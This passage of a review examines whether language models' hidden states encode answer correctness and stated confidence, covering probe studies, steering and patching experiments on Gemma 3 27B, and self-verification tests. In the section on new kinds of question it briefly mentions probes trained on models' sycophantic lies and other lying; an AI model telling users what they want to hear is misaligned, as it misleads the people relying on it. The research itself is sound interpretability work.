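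## Probes: what hidden states contain about correctness

Probes can detect more in a model's hidden states (its internal vectors) than lenses can, because lenses only measure support for particular tokens. But this flexibility also makes a probe's success harder to interpret.

### How to train a correctness probe

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, follows the recipe outlined in the first section, using 1,800 questions from a dataset and several layers of the model. Kale first compresses each vector of activations to the 128 directions along which it varies most. On 60% of the questions (less a tenth of these, set aside for choosing the best layer), Kale fits a logistic regression:

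p(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the compressed vector, w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. If w · h + b is 1.4, the probe gives the answer an 80% chance of being right, and if it is −1.4, the chance is 20%. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which is why researchers talk about a "correctness direction". Researchers test the probe on the other 40% of the questions. A harder test uses a different dataset.

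The token a probe reads determines what information it can use. At the last token of the question, a probe can only predict whether the model will answer correctly. After the answer, it can also use the answer itself. Some experimenters probe the token after the answer, but Kale probes the last token of a prompt that asks for a confidence rating, either before or after the model answers. The model produces its rating from the activations at this token, so any information the probe finds there was available to the model when it gave the rating.

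### Three early results

*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) reviews the three papers that started work on this question. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues showed models their own answers and measured the probability the models gave to the word "True". This method needs no access to the hidden states. When Xiao and colleagues tried it on four newer models, its average AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.69.

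In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to distinguish prepared true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann found a year later that these probes performed poorly after fairly basic changes to the data. In 2024, Orgad and colleagues studied models' own answers and found that information about correctness was concentrated at particular tokens, and that a model could encode the right answer while writing a wrong one. However, their probes transferred poorly to other datasets, where they did little better than a baseline that used output scores.

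### Probes compared with stated confidence

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They used a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, to predict from the model's hidden state at the first token of an answer whether the answer would be right. On trivia questions, predictions from each model's best layer were right 74% of the time on average, compared with 63% for always guessing the more common outcome.

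The probes' AUROCs on trivia ranged from 0.62 to 0.77. For five of the six models, the probe had a higher AUROC than the confidence the model stated after answering. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.65 for the probe.

Kale found a more consistent advantage in five open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The table shows the probes' average AUROC and their margin over stated confidence in a direct comparison.

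| Type of question | Probe before answer | Probe after answer | Gain over stated confidence, before | Gain over stated confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.70 | 0.76 | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.63 | 0.72 | +0.09 | +0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.63 | 0.67 | +0.05 | +0.07 |

On factual and logical questions, the probes also cut calibration error roughly in half, by 0.17 to 0.20. Some of this gain is expected because the probes learned how often the model is right from hundreds of marked answers, feedback the model didn't have. Relabelling the model's ratings, as with signal A in the first section, would also have improved their calibration but not their AUROC. The AUROC gains in the table are therefore better evidence that the activations contain information missing from the ratings.

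Probes predicted correctness better from activations after the answer than from those before it, but answering may not account for all of the difference. Kale trained a second set of predictors on only the pre-answer activations, using the probabilities assigned by the after-answer probes as targets instead of right-or-wrong marks. The AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73 on factual questions and from 0.63 to 0.70 on logical ones. The earlier activations must have contained information that the original probes missed, probably because a single right-or-wrong mark is a noisy measure of how likely the model was to succeed.

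### Middle layers or last layers?

Kale's probes were best calibrated around layers 16 to 24 and often got worse in later layers. Bhandari and colleagues also found a peak about halfway through three small models. But Liu and colleagues found that probes on hidden states improved with depth.

Kale's evidence for a late decline is weaker than it looks because the layer-by-layer results stop at layer 32, which is the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B but only halfway through Qwen3-32B. Llama does show a late decline. On factual questions, the AUROC after the answer fell from 0.79 at layer 16 to 0.66 at layer 32.

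Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of token at which the hidden states are read. The last layers prepare the next token. Liu and colleagues took their readings at the start of an answer, where the last layers hold the model's preferences among possible answers, which are informative about correctness. At the end of a request for a rating, those layers are preparing the rating, which is a poorer guide to correctness. This explanation remains a guess because no study here varies both the token and the layer while keeping everything else fixed.

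### Difficulty, topic and type of answer

Like a model's stated confidence, a probe can predict errors just by tracking how obscure a question's subject is. If longer answers are more often wrong, it can also predict errors by tracking answer length.

Refusals cause a similar problem. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that simple automatic marking puts "I don't know" in the same category as a confident falsehood. In the model's late layers, refusals formed a separate cluster without any training to find them. A probe could therefore get much of its score by detecting refusals, which are already visible in the text.

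Bhandari and colleagues tried to remove such shortcuts by changing what the probe predicts. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was correct.

| Model's answer | Added word | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | True | Fits |
| Right | False | Doesn't fit |
| Wrong | True | Doesn't fit |
| Wrong | False | Fits |

The four cases are equally common, so neither the answer's length nor the added word predicts the label by itself. The probes, small neural networks, still reached AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.76 on trivia questions.

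The design is weaker than it seems, because a probe can still succeed by combining the two clues. If short answers are more often right, a probe can learn that "True" tends to fit short answers and "False" long ones. A neural network can learn such a rule easily, but a linear probe can't unless the model's own layers have already combined the clues. The best linear probes scored lower, at 0.61 to 0.71, but their scores are arguably the stronger evidence that the model itself relates the word to some property of the answer.

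The cleanest control for difficulty is to compare two answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this with models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Across different questions, hidden states predicted correctness much better than simple text features did, but no better than a language model trained to judge the visible text. When both answers were to the same question, so that topic and difficulty were identical, hidden states still carried some information about correctness. Difficulty therefore explains much of what probes find, but apparently not all of it.

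Even a signal specific to the answer may not indicate whether the answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge. They distinguish two kinds of false answer. One kind produces a distinctive cluster of activations, which probes detect easily. The other comes from recalling a wrong association, and its activations largely overlap with those of correct answers. If a model had firmly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its error would presumably be of the second kind, and a probe would have trouble distinguishing it from a correct answer.

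### What probes add to the output

A probe, like layer agreement, should improve on the model's output scores as well as its stated confidence. Li, Ma and Wang therefore asked in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) how much hidden states add to everything else an observer could collect. Their baseline combined the prompt, the answer's text and format, the token scores, the agreement among repeated answers and, where available, the model's stated confidence. They then added a probe's score to this baseline.

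On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, this raised the AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 (confidence interval 0.026 to 0.052) when the baseline was given the model's full written response. When the models had to produce catalogue codes for security weaknesses and attack techniques, the gains were 0.004 or less. These small gains are little evidence about hidden states, because the generated code alone already identified Qwen's invented codes with an AUROC of 0.98, which left almost no room for improvement.

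Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, reached a similar conclusion with a much simpler probe. Using 50 labelled questions, they subtracted the average activations for incorrect answers from the average for correct ones. They tried the resulting direction on 12 models and three tests of general knowledge. In all 36 combinations, it did 3.4 to 26 points worse than the best baseline based on the model's scores for the answer letters. They describe the direction as a read-out of the model's decision about which answer to give. That would make it a first-order signal in Fleming and Daw's terms.

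The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where the direction beat the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41 points. But a direction built from the answers alone kept 96% of the accuracy. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from recognising true statements, which doesn't require monitoring how the model arrived at its choice. The advantage disappeared in Qwen2.5-14B, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the outputs of larger models catch up with what their hidden states contain.

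### Would another model's activations do as well?

If a probe reads a model's private knowledge of its own reliability, it should predict that model's success better from the model's own activations than from another model's activations on the same question. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with three models of similar size from Google, Meta and Alibaba. They trained probes to predict one model's success, using activations at the end of the question from either that model or one of the others.

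On the full set of test questions, other models' activations usually predicted a model's correctness about as well as its own did. The probes on Google's Gemma were often the best, even at predicting how a different model would do. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports much the same for larger models trained to predict correctness. Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's correctness better than Llama did, and the two did about equally well when the answers were hidden.

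Any two models were both right or both wrong on 75% to 80% of questions, so Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this overlap was hiding a private signal. They then looked only at questions where one model succeeded and the other failed. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had a small but consistent advantage of about 5%, statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On mathematics, there was still no advantage.

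This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage. A probe on the other model's activations partly detects that model's own chances of success. On these questions, the other model's result is always the opposite of the one the probe has to predict, so a signal that would normally help the probe misleads it. But this could only happen if activations contained something specific to each model, so the basic conclusion for factual questions still holds. The difference plausibly comes from memory, because the same equations are hard for both models for the same reasons, but the models have different gaps in what they remember.

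Researchers who only want to catch errors don't need activations from the model that wrote the text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trains probes on a separate observer model that reads text written by others. On one set of unseen question-answering examples, the probes had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.94. Because they did not use the writer's hidden states, whatever they detected was not the writer's self-assessment.

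The probe itself may also do part of the assessment. Kale found that small neural networks were much worse calibrated than linear probes, and took this as a sign that the activations already represent the information simply. Bhandari and colleagues found that neural networks beat the best linear probes by 0.05 to 0.10. The results are compatible, since Kale used 600 training examples and Bhandari and colleagues used over 600,000. With that much data, a neural network probe can learn relationships that the language model never computed. This is less likely with a direction that can be found from only 50 labelled questions.

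### New kinds of question

By the criterion in the earlier section on brains, a signal must be abstract to support metacognition, meaning it should work whatever the source of the evidence. Correctness probes mostly fail this test. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that linear probes generally did not transfer to new tasks, and the directions they learned for different tasks had little in common. Probes in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) transferred well between two sets of mathematics problems, but not reliably from logic to mathematics. Kale likewise found that predictors trained on one dataset worked on others in the same domain, but gave no consistent benefit across domains.

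Better labels help when the test questions are closer to the training questions. Bhandari and colleagues trained their probes only on trivia, then tested them on two other sets of factual questions. The AUROCs were 0.68 to 0.74 on the first set and 0.57 to 0.68 on the second, which asks about obscure people and things, compared with 0.61 to 0.69 and 0.54 to 0.64 for ordinary right-or-wrong probes. The new probes scored higher in five of the six comparisons, but they also read a different token, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

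When Bhandari and colleagues limited the probe for one model to the 64 main directions in that model's activations, it kept 85% of its above-chance performance on trivia but only 56% on the obscure questions. A probe that uses few directions may therefore do well on familiar data but miss the part of the signal that generalizes best.

Another option is to train on more kinds of data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), which covers truth and honesty more broadly, probes on Llama-3.3-70B were nearly perfect on the type of data they were trained on. Those trained on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, failed on ordinary true and false statements. One trained on another form of lying had an AUROC of 0.28, so it mostly ranked statements the wrong way round. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them. This shows that a general direction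 exists in the activations, but not that it has a special role in the model, because training on every type favors any direction that works for all of them.

### Being right and sounding sure

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied the geometry of activations to find out why stated confidence is so poor if activations contain a usable estimate of correctness. They had models attempt each question 50 times and trained a linear probe to predict the share of correct attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy when they grouped questions by accuracy. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when they asked only for a rating.

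They compared the two probes' directions, u and v, using the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine between the two directions was below 0.04 at every layer, so they were almost at right angles. Miao and Ungar concluded that the model encodes its likelihood of being correct separately from its stated confidence.

A right angle between two probe directions is weaker evidence that they measure different things than it may seem. Qwen2.5-7B has vectors of 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of only about ±0.02. Probes at right angles can also make identical predictions. For example, if two numbers in the activations rise and fall together on every question, a probe that uses only the first will match a probe that uses only the second, even though their cosine is 0.

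Because a single pair of directions might mislead, Miao and Ungar extracted ten directions for each property. The average angle between the two sets was 76° to 80°, compared with about 79° for random sets. This makes a large shared component unlikely, but the test still compares the probes' weights rather than their predictions. Ratings and accuracy can't be wholly unrelated, because the confidence that Kale's open models stated after answering predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.71.

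The result also depends on the prompt. Miao and Ungar subtracted average activations for low confidence from those for high confidence, did the same for accuracy, and measured the cosine similarity between the two differences. It reached +0.26, a modest overlap, when the model only had to rate its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the model had to give both a rating and a solution. They attribute this reversal to reasoning that interferes with the assessment of confidence. But the rating came first in the requested output, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Written reasoning therefore can't have caused the reversal, though the instruction to solve the problem may have.

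Miao and Ungar call overconfidence a failure to read out knowledge the model already has. Their accuracy probe uses activations from the end of the prompt, where Ashuach and colleagues found that another model's activations usually predict success about as well as the model's own. Miao and Ungar don't compare the two. It is safer to claim only that the activations contain enough information for an outside program, trained on graded answers, to produce better confidence ratings than the model does.

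## Interventions: how a stated confidence is produced

To find out whether a model rates its own answer using the information that probes detect, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the rating changes too. The most thorough experiments of this kind are in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, where Kumaran and colleagues studied Gemma 3 27B. They tested whether the model works out its confidence only when someone asks for it, or does so earlier and stores the result. They also tested whether stated confidence is just a read-out of the answer's log-probability.

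### One prompt, two hypotheses

The researchers first collected Gemma's answers to trivia questions, most of them a few tokens long. They then placed each answer in a new prompt, which had these parts in order:

1. An opening sentence, which announces a question and an answer the model gave earlier.
2. The question.
3. The answer.
4. A line break. This is the post-answer token.
5. A request to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90% to 100%), without any reasoning.
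6. The word "Confidence" and a colon. This final colon is the last token of the prompt, and its vector produces the rating.

The just-in-time hypothesis is that the model computes its confidence at the final colon by looking back at the question and answer. The cached-retrieval hypothesis is that the model computes its confidence as it processes the answer, stores the result at the post-answer token, and retrieves it when asked for a rating. Both hypotheses predict that changes at the final colon will affect the rating. Only cached retrieval predicts that changes at the post-answer token will also affect it, and that this effect will appear in earlier layers.

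Because the model can attend only to earlier text, a confidence signal at the post-answer token can't be a response to the request that follows. However, the opening sentence presents the text as a past answer, which may lead the model to evaluate it. Kumaran and colleagues argue that reading an answer and writing it produce the same activations, but this is true only if the preceding text is the same. Gemma wrote its answers under a different prompt, which began with the instructions about confidence. The experiments can therefore show that the signal exists before the request, but not that the model assesses every answer it writes in ordinary use.

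### Steering and patching

To find a direction for confidence, the researchers averaged Gemma's activations for 25 answers it rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 it rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the direction does more than separate correct answers from incorrect ones. They then added or subtracted this direction at one token and one layer at a time, scaled to 6% or 15% of the typical length of the activation vectors there.

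Steering at the post-answer token moved the ratings up or down as cached retrieval predicts, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect peaked at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the first token of the answer or at the token just after the post-answer token, which served as a control. Steering at the answer's last token also changed the ratings, but the researchers set this result aside because a change there could alter the answer as well as the confidence in it.

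Large changes to activations can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to confidence. Kumaran and colleagues report that all their interventions stayed within the natural variation between trials. This is true of the weaker steering, but the stronger steering reduced the cosine similarity between the original and altered vectors to between 0.992 and 0.994, below the usual range of 0.998 to 1. Similar distortion at the control token didn't affect the ratings, which is stronger evidence against such disruption.

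Patching tests whether the post-answer token holds enough information to restore a rating. The researchers took 200 answers with high ratings and replaced the answer tokens with averages, which sent confidence down to the lowest class. They then restored the original vector at one token and one layer, and calculated how much of the lost confidence returned:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

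Recovery at the post-answer token should be zero if that token played no part in the rating. At layer 25 it was 24.3%, compared with −1.4% at the control token. That would bring a rating that had fallen from 85% to 5% back up to about 24%. Restoring the vectors at the final colon brought back nearly all the confidence, but only after layer 30, as expected, since the colon's late vectors lead directly to the rating.

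Patching the post-answer token restored about a quarter of the lost confidence. The researchers note that the damaged answer still affected every other token and layer, and they accept that cached retrieval may be one of several overlapping mechanisms.

### Ablation and swaps

Ablation tests whether the rating needs the post-answer token. The researchers replaced the token's vector with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. This partly disrupted the ratings, most of all at layer 25, whereas just-in-time computation predicts no effect. Ablating the final colon in the same way had an effect after layer 30, and ablating the control token again had none.

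These results don't rule out that the post-answer token stores a summary of the answer, from which the model computes its confidence later. To test this, the researchers moved post-answer vectors from one trial to another. If the vectors held only the answer's content, a transplanted vector should cause the same disruption whether the donor trial had high or low confidence. If they held confidence, the recipient's rating should shift towards the donor's.

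Swapping in vectors from low-confidence trials lowered high ratings, and swapping in vectors from high-confidence trials raised low ones. Both shifts were larger than those from swaps between trials with similar confidence. The effect peaked at layer 26. The researchers matched the trials in each swap on question and answer length, so length can't account for the effect.

Familiarity could explain this result, though. Gemma is presumably more confident about well-known subjects, so a high-confidence vector may encode that the subject is well known. Moving that vector would then raise the rating even if it contained no assessment of the particular answer.

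### The route from answer to rating

To trace how the information moves, the researchers blocked attention between chosen tokens and counted how many ratings changed. They first blocked attention from the final colon to the question and answer. Under just-in-time computation, this should change many ratings, but only about 10% changed, no more than when they blocked attention from the colon to the control token.

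But blocking the colon's attention to the post-answer token also had no effect. The request in this prompt is more than a hundred tokens long, and information could have passed through those tokens instead. So the researchers wrote a much shorter request for a rating from 0 to 9, and blocked attention across 12 layers at a time.

| Prompt | What the researchers blocked | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
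| Short | Final colon reading the control token | about 10% |
| Short | Final colon reading the question and answer | about 10% |
| Short | Final colon reading the post-answer token | about 21%, at layers 30–36 |
| Short | Post-answer token reading the answer | about 20%, at layers 22–28 |
| Long | All later tokens reading the post-answer token | 20% |
| Long | All later tokens reading the answer | 70% |
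| Long | All later tokens except the post-answer token reading the answer | 40% |

With the short prompt, information moves in an order that fits cached retrieval. It passes from the answer to the post-answer token first, then from the post-answer token to the colon several layers later.

In the last two rows, 40% of ratings changed when only the post-answer token could read the answer, 30 percentage points fewer than when no token could. This route therefore matters, but other tokens must normally pass on information about the answer too. In the long prompt, these include the words of the request itself, so the model could assess the answer there, after being asked to. The blocking experiments rule out just-in-time computation as the main process at the final colon, but not at the tokens between the post-answer token and the colon. Kumaran and colleagues conclude more broadly that the experiments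 rule out just-in-time computation.

### Other prompts, datasets and models

The post-answer token also affected ratings when Gemma gave a number from 0 to 100, and when it answered mathematics problems or multiple-choice questions. On the multiple-choice questions, swaps mostly raised low ratings and had little effect on high ones. Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers to Gemma's 62, gave similar results, although steering had weaker effects.

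The results were more mixed for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain". After the researchers corrupted the question, reasoning and answer together, restoring the post-answer token brought back a substantial part of the lost confidence. Swaps also changed its ratings, again mainly by raising low ones. But ablating the post-answer token had no more effect than ablating the control.

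Probes suggested a reason. Information about the eventual rating built up during Magistral's reasoning, and the last reasoning token held about as much of it as the post-answer token. Kumaran and colleagues think the final colon can get the information from the reasoning if the post-answer token is missing. If they are right, the post-answer token is sufficient to influence the rating in a reasoning model, but not necessary for it.

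Independent researchers have confirmed that they can steer a model's stated confidence, but have not confirmed that the model stores it at the post-answer token. Miao and Ungar asked models how confident they were that they could solve a problem, without letting them solve it. They asked each question under 11 instructions designed to elicit confidence ranging from low to high, and compared the activations within each question to cancel out differences in topic and difficulty. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering along the resulting direction moved average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%.

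A direction found on mathematics problems also changed stated confidence on other subjects, but much more in some models than in others. Going from the strongest downward steering to the strongest upward steering raised confidence on trivia questions from 6% to 77% in Llama but only from 53% to 64% in Qwen2.5-7B. The added vectors were up to 75% as long as a typical activation, five times the maximum in the main Gemma experiments. Because these models had not answered yet, the direction can't represent an assessment of an answer. It may partly represent how confident the model was told to sound. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) had already found that a single direction controls how much uncertainty a model expresses.

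Miao and Ungar then used their accuracy probe to choose a steering strength for each problem. This reduced the calibration error on mathematics from 15–36 percentage points, depending on the model, to 3–11. The probe estimates accuracy, and steering makes the model report that estimate.

### From the final token to the output

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that make its confidence ratings too high. They studied two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced each wrong answer with the correct one and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. In some cases confidence fell sharply, meaning the model was more confident in its own mistake than in the correct answer.

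The researchers used these cases to identify which components favour high ratings over low ones. Most of these components were in the middle and late layers, and they were largely the same across three sets of questions. When the researchers removed the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, the preference for high ratings shrank by 74% to 79%.

Replacing the output of Llama's ten most important components with averages reduced its calibration error on one dataset from 0.57 to 0.02. This may only have corrected overconfidence, without making the ratings better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers altered these components only at the last token of the prompt, so the results are compatible with late layers inflating a confidence signal that reaches that token from earlier ones.

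In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) attribute much of models' overconfidence to a failure to base ratings on the answers the models gave. The patching experiment is compatible with this explanation, even though Gemma's confidence collapsed when its answer was replaced with averaged tokens, which don't form a real answer. The collapse shows that Gemma's rating responds to the loss of the answer, but detecting that loss is much easier than telling a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

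*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of neurons in the final layer that affect how sharply the model prefers one output token to another. Entropy neurons write strongly in directions that the output matrix maps to almost zero. This makes the final vector longer, so the rescaling step shrinks everything else in it, and the output scores move closer together. If they halved the scores of 5, 2 and 1 from the earlier example, Paris would still come first, but its probability would fall from 94% to 74%, while Lyon's would rise from 5% to 16% and Toulouse's from 2% to 10%. Token-frequency neurons move the output probabilities towards or away from how often each token occurs in text generally.

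*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested the first mechanism by ablating three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium. The spread of the probabilities changed a lot, but the predicted tokens hardly changed. Entropy neurons could therefore change how a model splits probability between "Likely" and "Highly likely", but they would rarely change the rating it gives if the program always takes the most probable token. They also don't seem to explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models, since *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in both.

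### More information than log-probability

Kumaran and colleagues also asked whether stated confidence is only a read-out of log-probability. They calculated six summaries of the log-probabilities of the tokens in Gemma's answers: the average, the lowest, the highest, the variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together, these explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence (measured by R²), while the rating Gemma had given the same answer under the earlier prompt explained 40%.

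To find out what the post-answer activations add, they calculated

R²(added) = R²(activations and log-probabilities) − R²(log-probabilities)

This reached 0.38, so the activations explained a further 38% of the variation on top of the 10%. The figure depends on how the probe is fitted. In another analysis with different settings, the activations alone explained about 75%. The 38% comes from layer 40, well after the layers where steering and patching worked best and where the final colon takes information from the post-answer token. Some of the information at layer 40 may therefore arrive too late to affect the rating.

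Even so, Gemma's ratings reflect more than the log-probabilities of its answers. Kumaran and colleagues regard this as evidence for a second-order process, in which the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

That step needs more support, because log-probability captures very little of the state that produced the answer. The state consists of vectors with thousands of numbers each, and may encode how familiar the subject is or how easily the model retrieved the fact. A rating based on familiarity or ease of retrieval would contain more information than log-probability even if the model never evaluated its answer separately.

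In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) examined Gemma's activations on multiple-choice questions at the colon just before the answer, where the model predicts the first answer token. These activations explained up to 39% of the variation in the confidence Gemma stated later, 27 percentage points more than calibrated log-probability did. Gemma had not yet given an answer at that point, so information beyond log-probability doesn't have to come from an evaluation made afterwards.

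### Is there a separate evaluation?

The best evidence for a separate evaluation comes from interventions on the colon before the answer in the trivia experiments. If stated confidence came from the model's state at that token, changing the state should change the rating. Kumaran and colleagues steered, patched and ablated the activations there, but this had no more effect than doing the same at a control token. Probes at the colon explained only about 20% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with about 75% at the post-answer token. This is strong evidence against the simplest first-order account, in which the model derives its stated confidence from the colon's activation vector alone.

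These interventions are weaker evidence against first-order accounts in general. The vector at the colon produces only the first token of the answer, and the vectors within the answer produce the rest. Those vectors could also carry first-order evidence, and steering the answer's last token did change the rating. The ablation result is also weaker because other tokens may hold the same information, as Kumaran and colleagues suppose for Magistral. They did not repeat these interventions on multiple-choice questions, where the model can compare the options before it answers and the colon carries much more information about confidence.

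The post-decisional model could also explain these results. Zhao and colleagues replaced a wrong answer with the correct one, but this doesn't distinguish the post-decisional model from the second-order model, because it changes both the available evidence and the answer the language model appears to have given.

If the extra information in stated confidence came from a good evaluation of the answer, it should help predict whether the answer is right. On the trivia questions, however, Gemma's stated confidence predicted correctness less well (AUROC 0.71) than its average log-probability did (0.75). In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) isolated the extra information in four models that answered multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, by removing from stated confidence everything that calibrated log-probability could predict.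 The remainder had a median AUROC of 0.49 for correctness, which is no better than guessing, but 0.64 for whether the model would later stand by its answer or withdraw it.

Probes on activations at the post-answer token showed the same imbalance. In Gemma 4 31B, they predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer with an AUROC of 0.94, before the model had seen the prompt offering that choice. They predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Probes at the end of the question, before the answer, predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.68, so most of the signal can't come from the question's difficulty or topic alone.

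Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer. This would still be a form of self-assessment, but a poor guide to the truth when a model is ready to commit to wrong answers. Models also differ in how separate stated confidence is from log-probability. At the post-answer token, the directions for the two had a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 in the most relevant layers of Gemma 4, but about 0.80 in Gemma 3. Most of the evidence for a separate evaluation comes from Gemma 3.

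## Error-detection experiments: can a model tell that its answer is wrong?

If a model evaluates its answers separately from choosing them, it should sometimes reject an answer it has just given, so error detection is the strongest test of the first-order model. Under greedy decoding, the answer a model gives almost always has the highest output score. A signal that regularly ranks a different answer higher must therefore contain information beyond those scores.

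### Answer, verify, correct

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, published in April 2026, Kumaran and colleagues put 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B in three steps:

1. Gemma gave a short answer without any reasoning, and rated its confidence.
2. A new prompt showed Gemma the question and its answer, labelled "Your answer", and asked whether the answer was correct, yes or no.
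3. Another prompt showed the question, the answer and Gemma's verdict, and asked what Gemma believed the correct answer to be.

Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% initially to 79.2% at the end. In the verification step, it approved 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. By these figures, about 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong. Approval was much less informative, because about 82% of approved answers were right, not far above the initial 75.5%.

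Kumaran and colleagues measured how well the verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones with d′, which here is

d′ = z(share of right answers approved) − z(share of wrong answers approved)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2.05. A model that approved right and wrong answers equally often would have a d′ of 0. The rounded percentages above give 2.05 − 0.47, or about 1.6; the study's exact figure is 1.67.

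Gemma missed most of its errors largely because it was biased towards approving answers. With the same d′ and no bias, it would catch about 80% of its errors but also reject about 20% of its right answers.

Even a first-order system can judge that its best answer to an open question is probably wrong, so the case against the first-order model depends on what determines that judgment.

### What predicts the verdict

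Kumaran and colleagues tested which signals separated the wrong answers Gemma approved from the wrong answers it rejected. Average log-probability did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.481, while the confidence Gemma had stated in the first step reached 0.737. An appendix gives 0.530 and 0.703, which lead to the same conclusion. The difference was smaller for Qwen 2.5 7B, at 0.534 for log-probability and 0.655 for stated confidence.

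This is good evidence that the verdict is not a read-out of log-probability. It is weaker evidence that Gemma can judge whether an answer is true, because every answer in the comparison was wrong. The result shows only that two of Gemma's assessments of the same answer tend to match.

The d′ of 1.67 more directly measures how well the model tells right answers from wrong ones. If the two bell curves are equally wide, it corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.88, compared with 0.76 for log-probability and 0.74 for stated confidence. This suggests that the verification step uses information that neither of the other measures captures. But Gemma's verdicts provide only one cut-off, and an extreme one, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumption of equal widths.

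The activations at the post-answer token predicted the verdict better still. For wrong answers, a linear probe at layer 30 had an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for log-probability and stated confidence combined. This token comes before the request to verify, so much of the verdict was already determined by then. The comparison favours the probe, though, because it used activations from the same run that produced the verdict, whereas the log-probability and stated confidence came from an earlier run with a different prompt.

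The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of Gemma's verdict but only at 0.46 with whether the answer was right. Kumaran later found the same imbalance for the decision to keep or withdraw an answer.

### Which errors the model can correct

Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had approved. The 97% is less impressive because the third prompt reminded Gemma that it had just called the answer incorrect. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, its new answer was right only about a third of the time, whether or not it had detected the error.

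By these percentages, Gemma had approved 328 (38%) of the 856 wrong answers it later changed. Much of the rise in accuracy therefore came from errors that Gemma had not detected. Kumaran and colleagues argue that greedy decoding rules out lucky resampling, so the improvement must come from an evaluation after the first answer. However, the third prompt was worded differently from the first, and Gemma's replies to it often included reasoning, which the first prompt had forbidden. Either difference could improve the answers. A simple control would use the third prompt with the original answer and verdict removed.

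Neither stated confidence nor the strength of the verdict predicted which changes would succeed. The post-answer activations did, but only modestly, with an AUROC of 0.614. A baseline that used only word frequencies and text lengths to predict whether second answers were right reached 0.585, possibly on a different set of trials, so the advantage of the activations on trivia may be small. The activations were more predictive for Qwen (0.679), and much more predictive when Gemma had to classify how two sentences relate to each other (0.862).

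### Restoring and removing the signal

Kumaran and colleagues used the same kinds of intervention as in their study of stated confidence. On 1,000 trivia questions, they replaced the answer in the verification prompt with averaged tokens, which reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original activations at one token and one layer.

| Token restored | Best layer | d′ | Share of the loss recovered |
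|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 15 | 1.23 | about 100% |
| Post-answer token | 30 | 0.89 | about 74% |
| Last token of the prompt | 35 | 1.25 | about 107% |
| Token after the post-answer token | any | no change | none |

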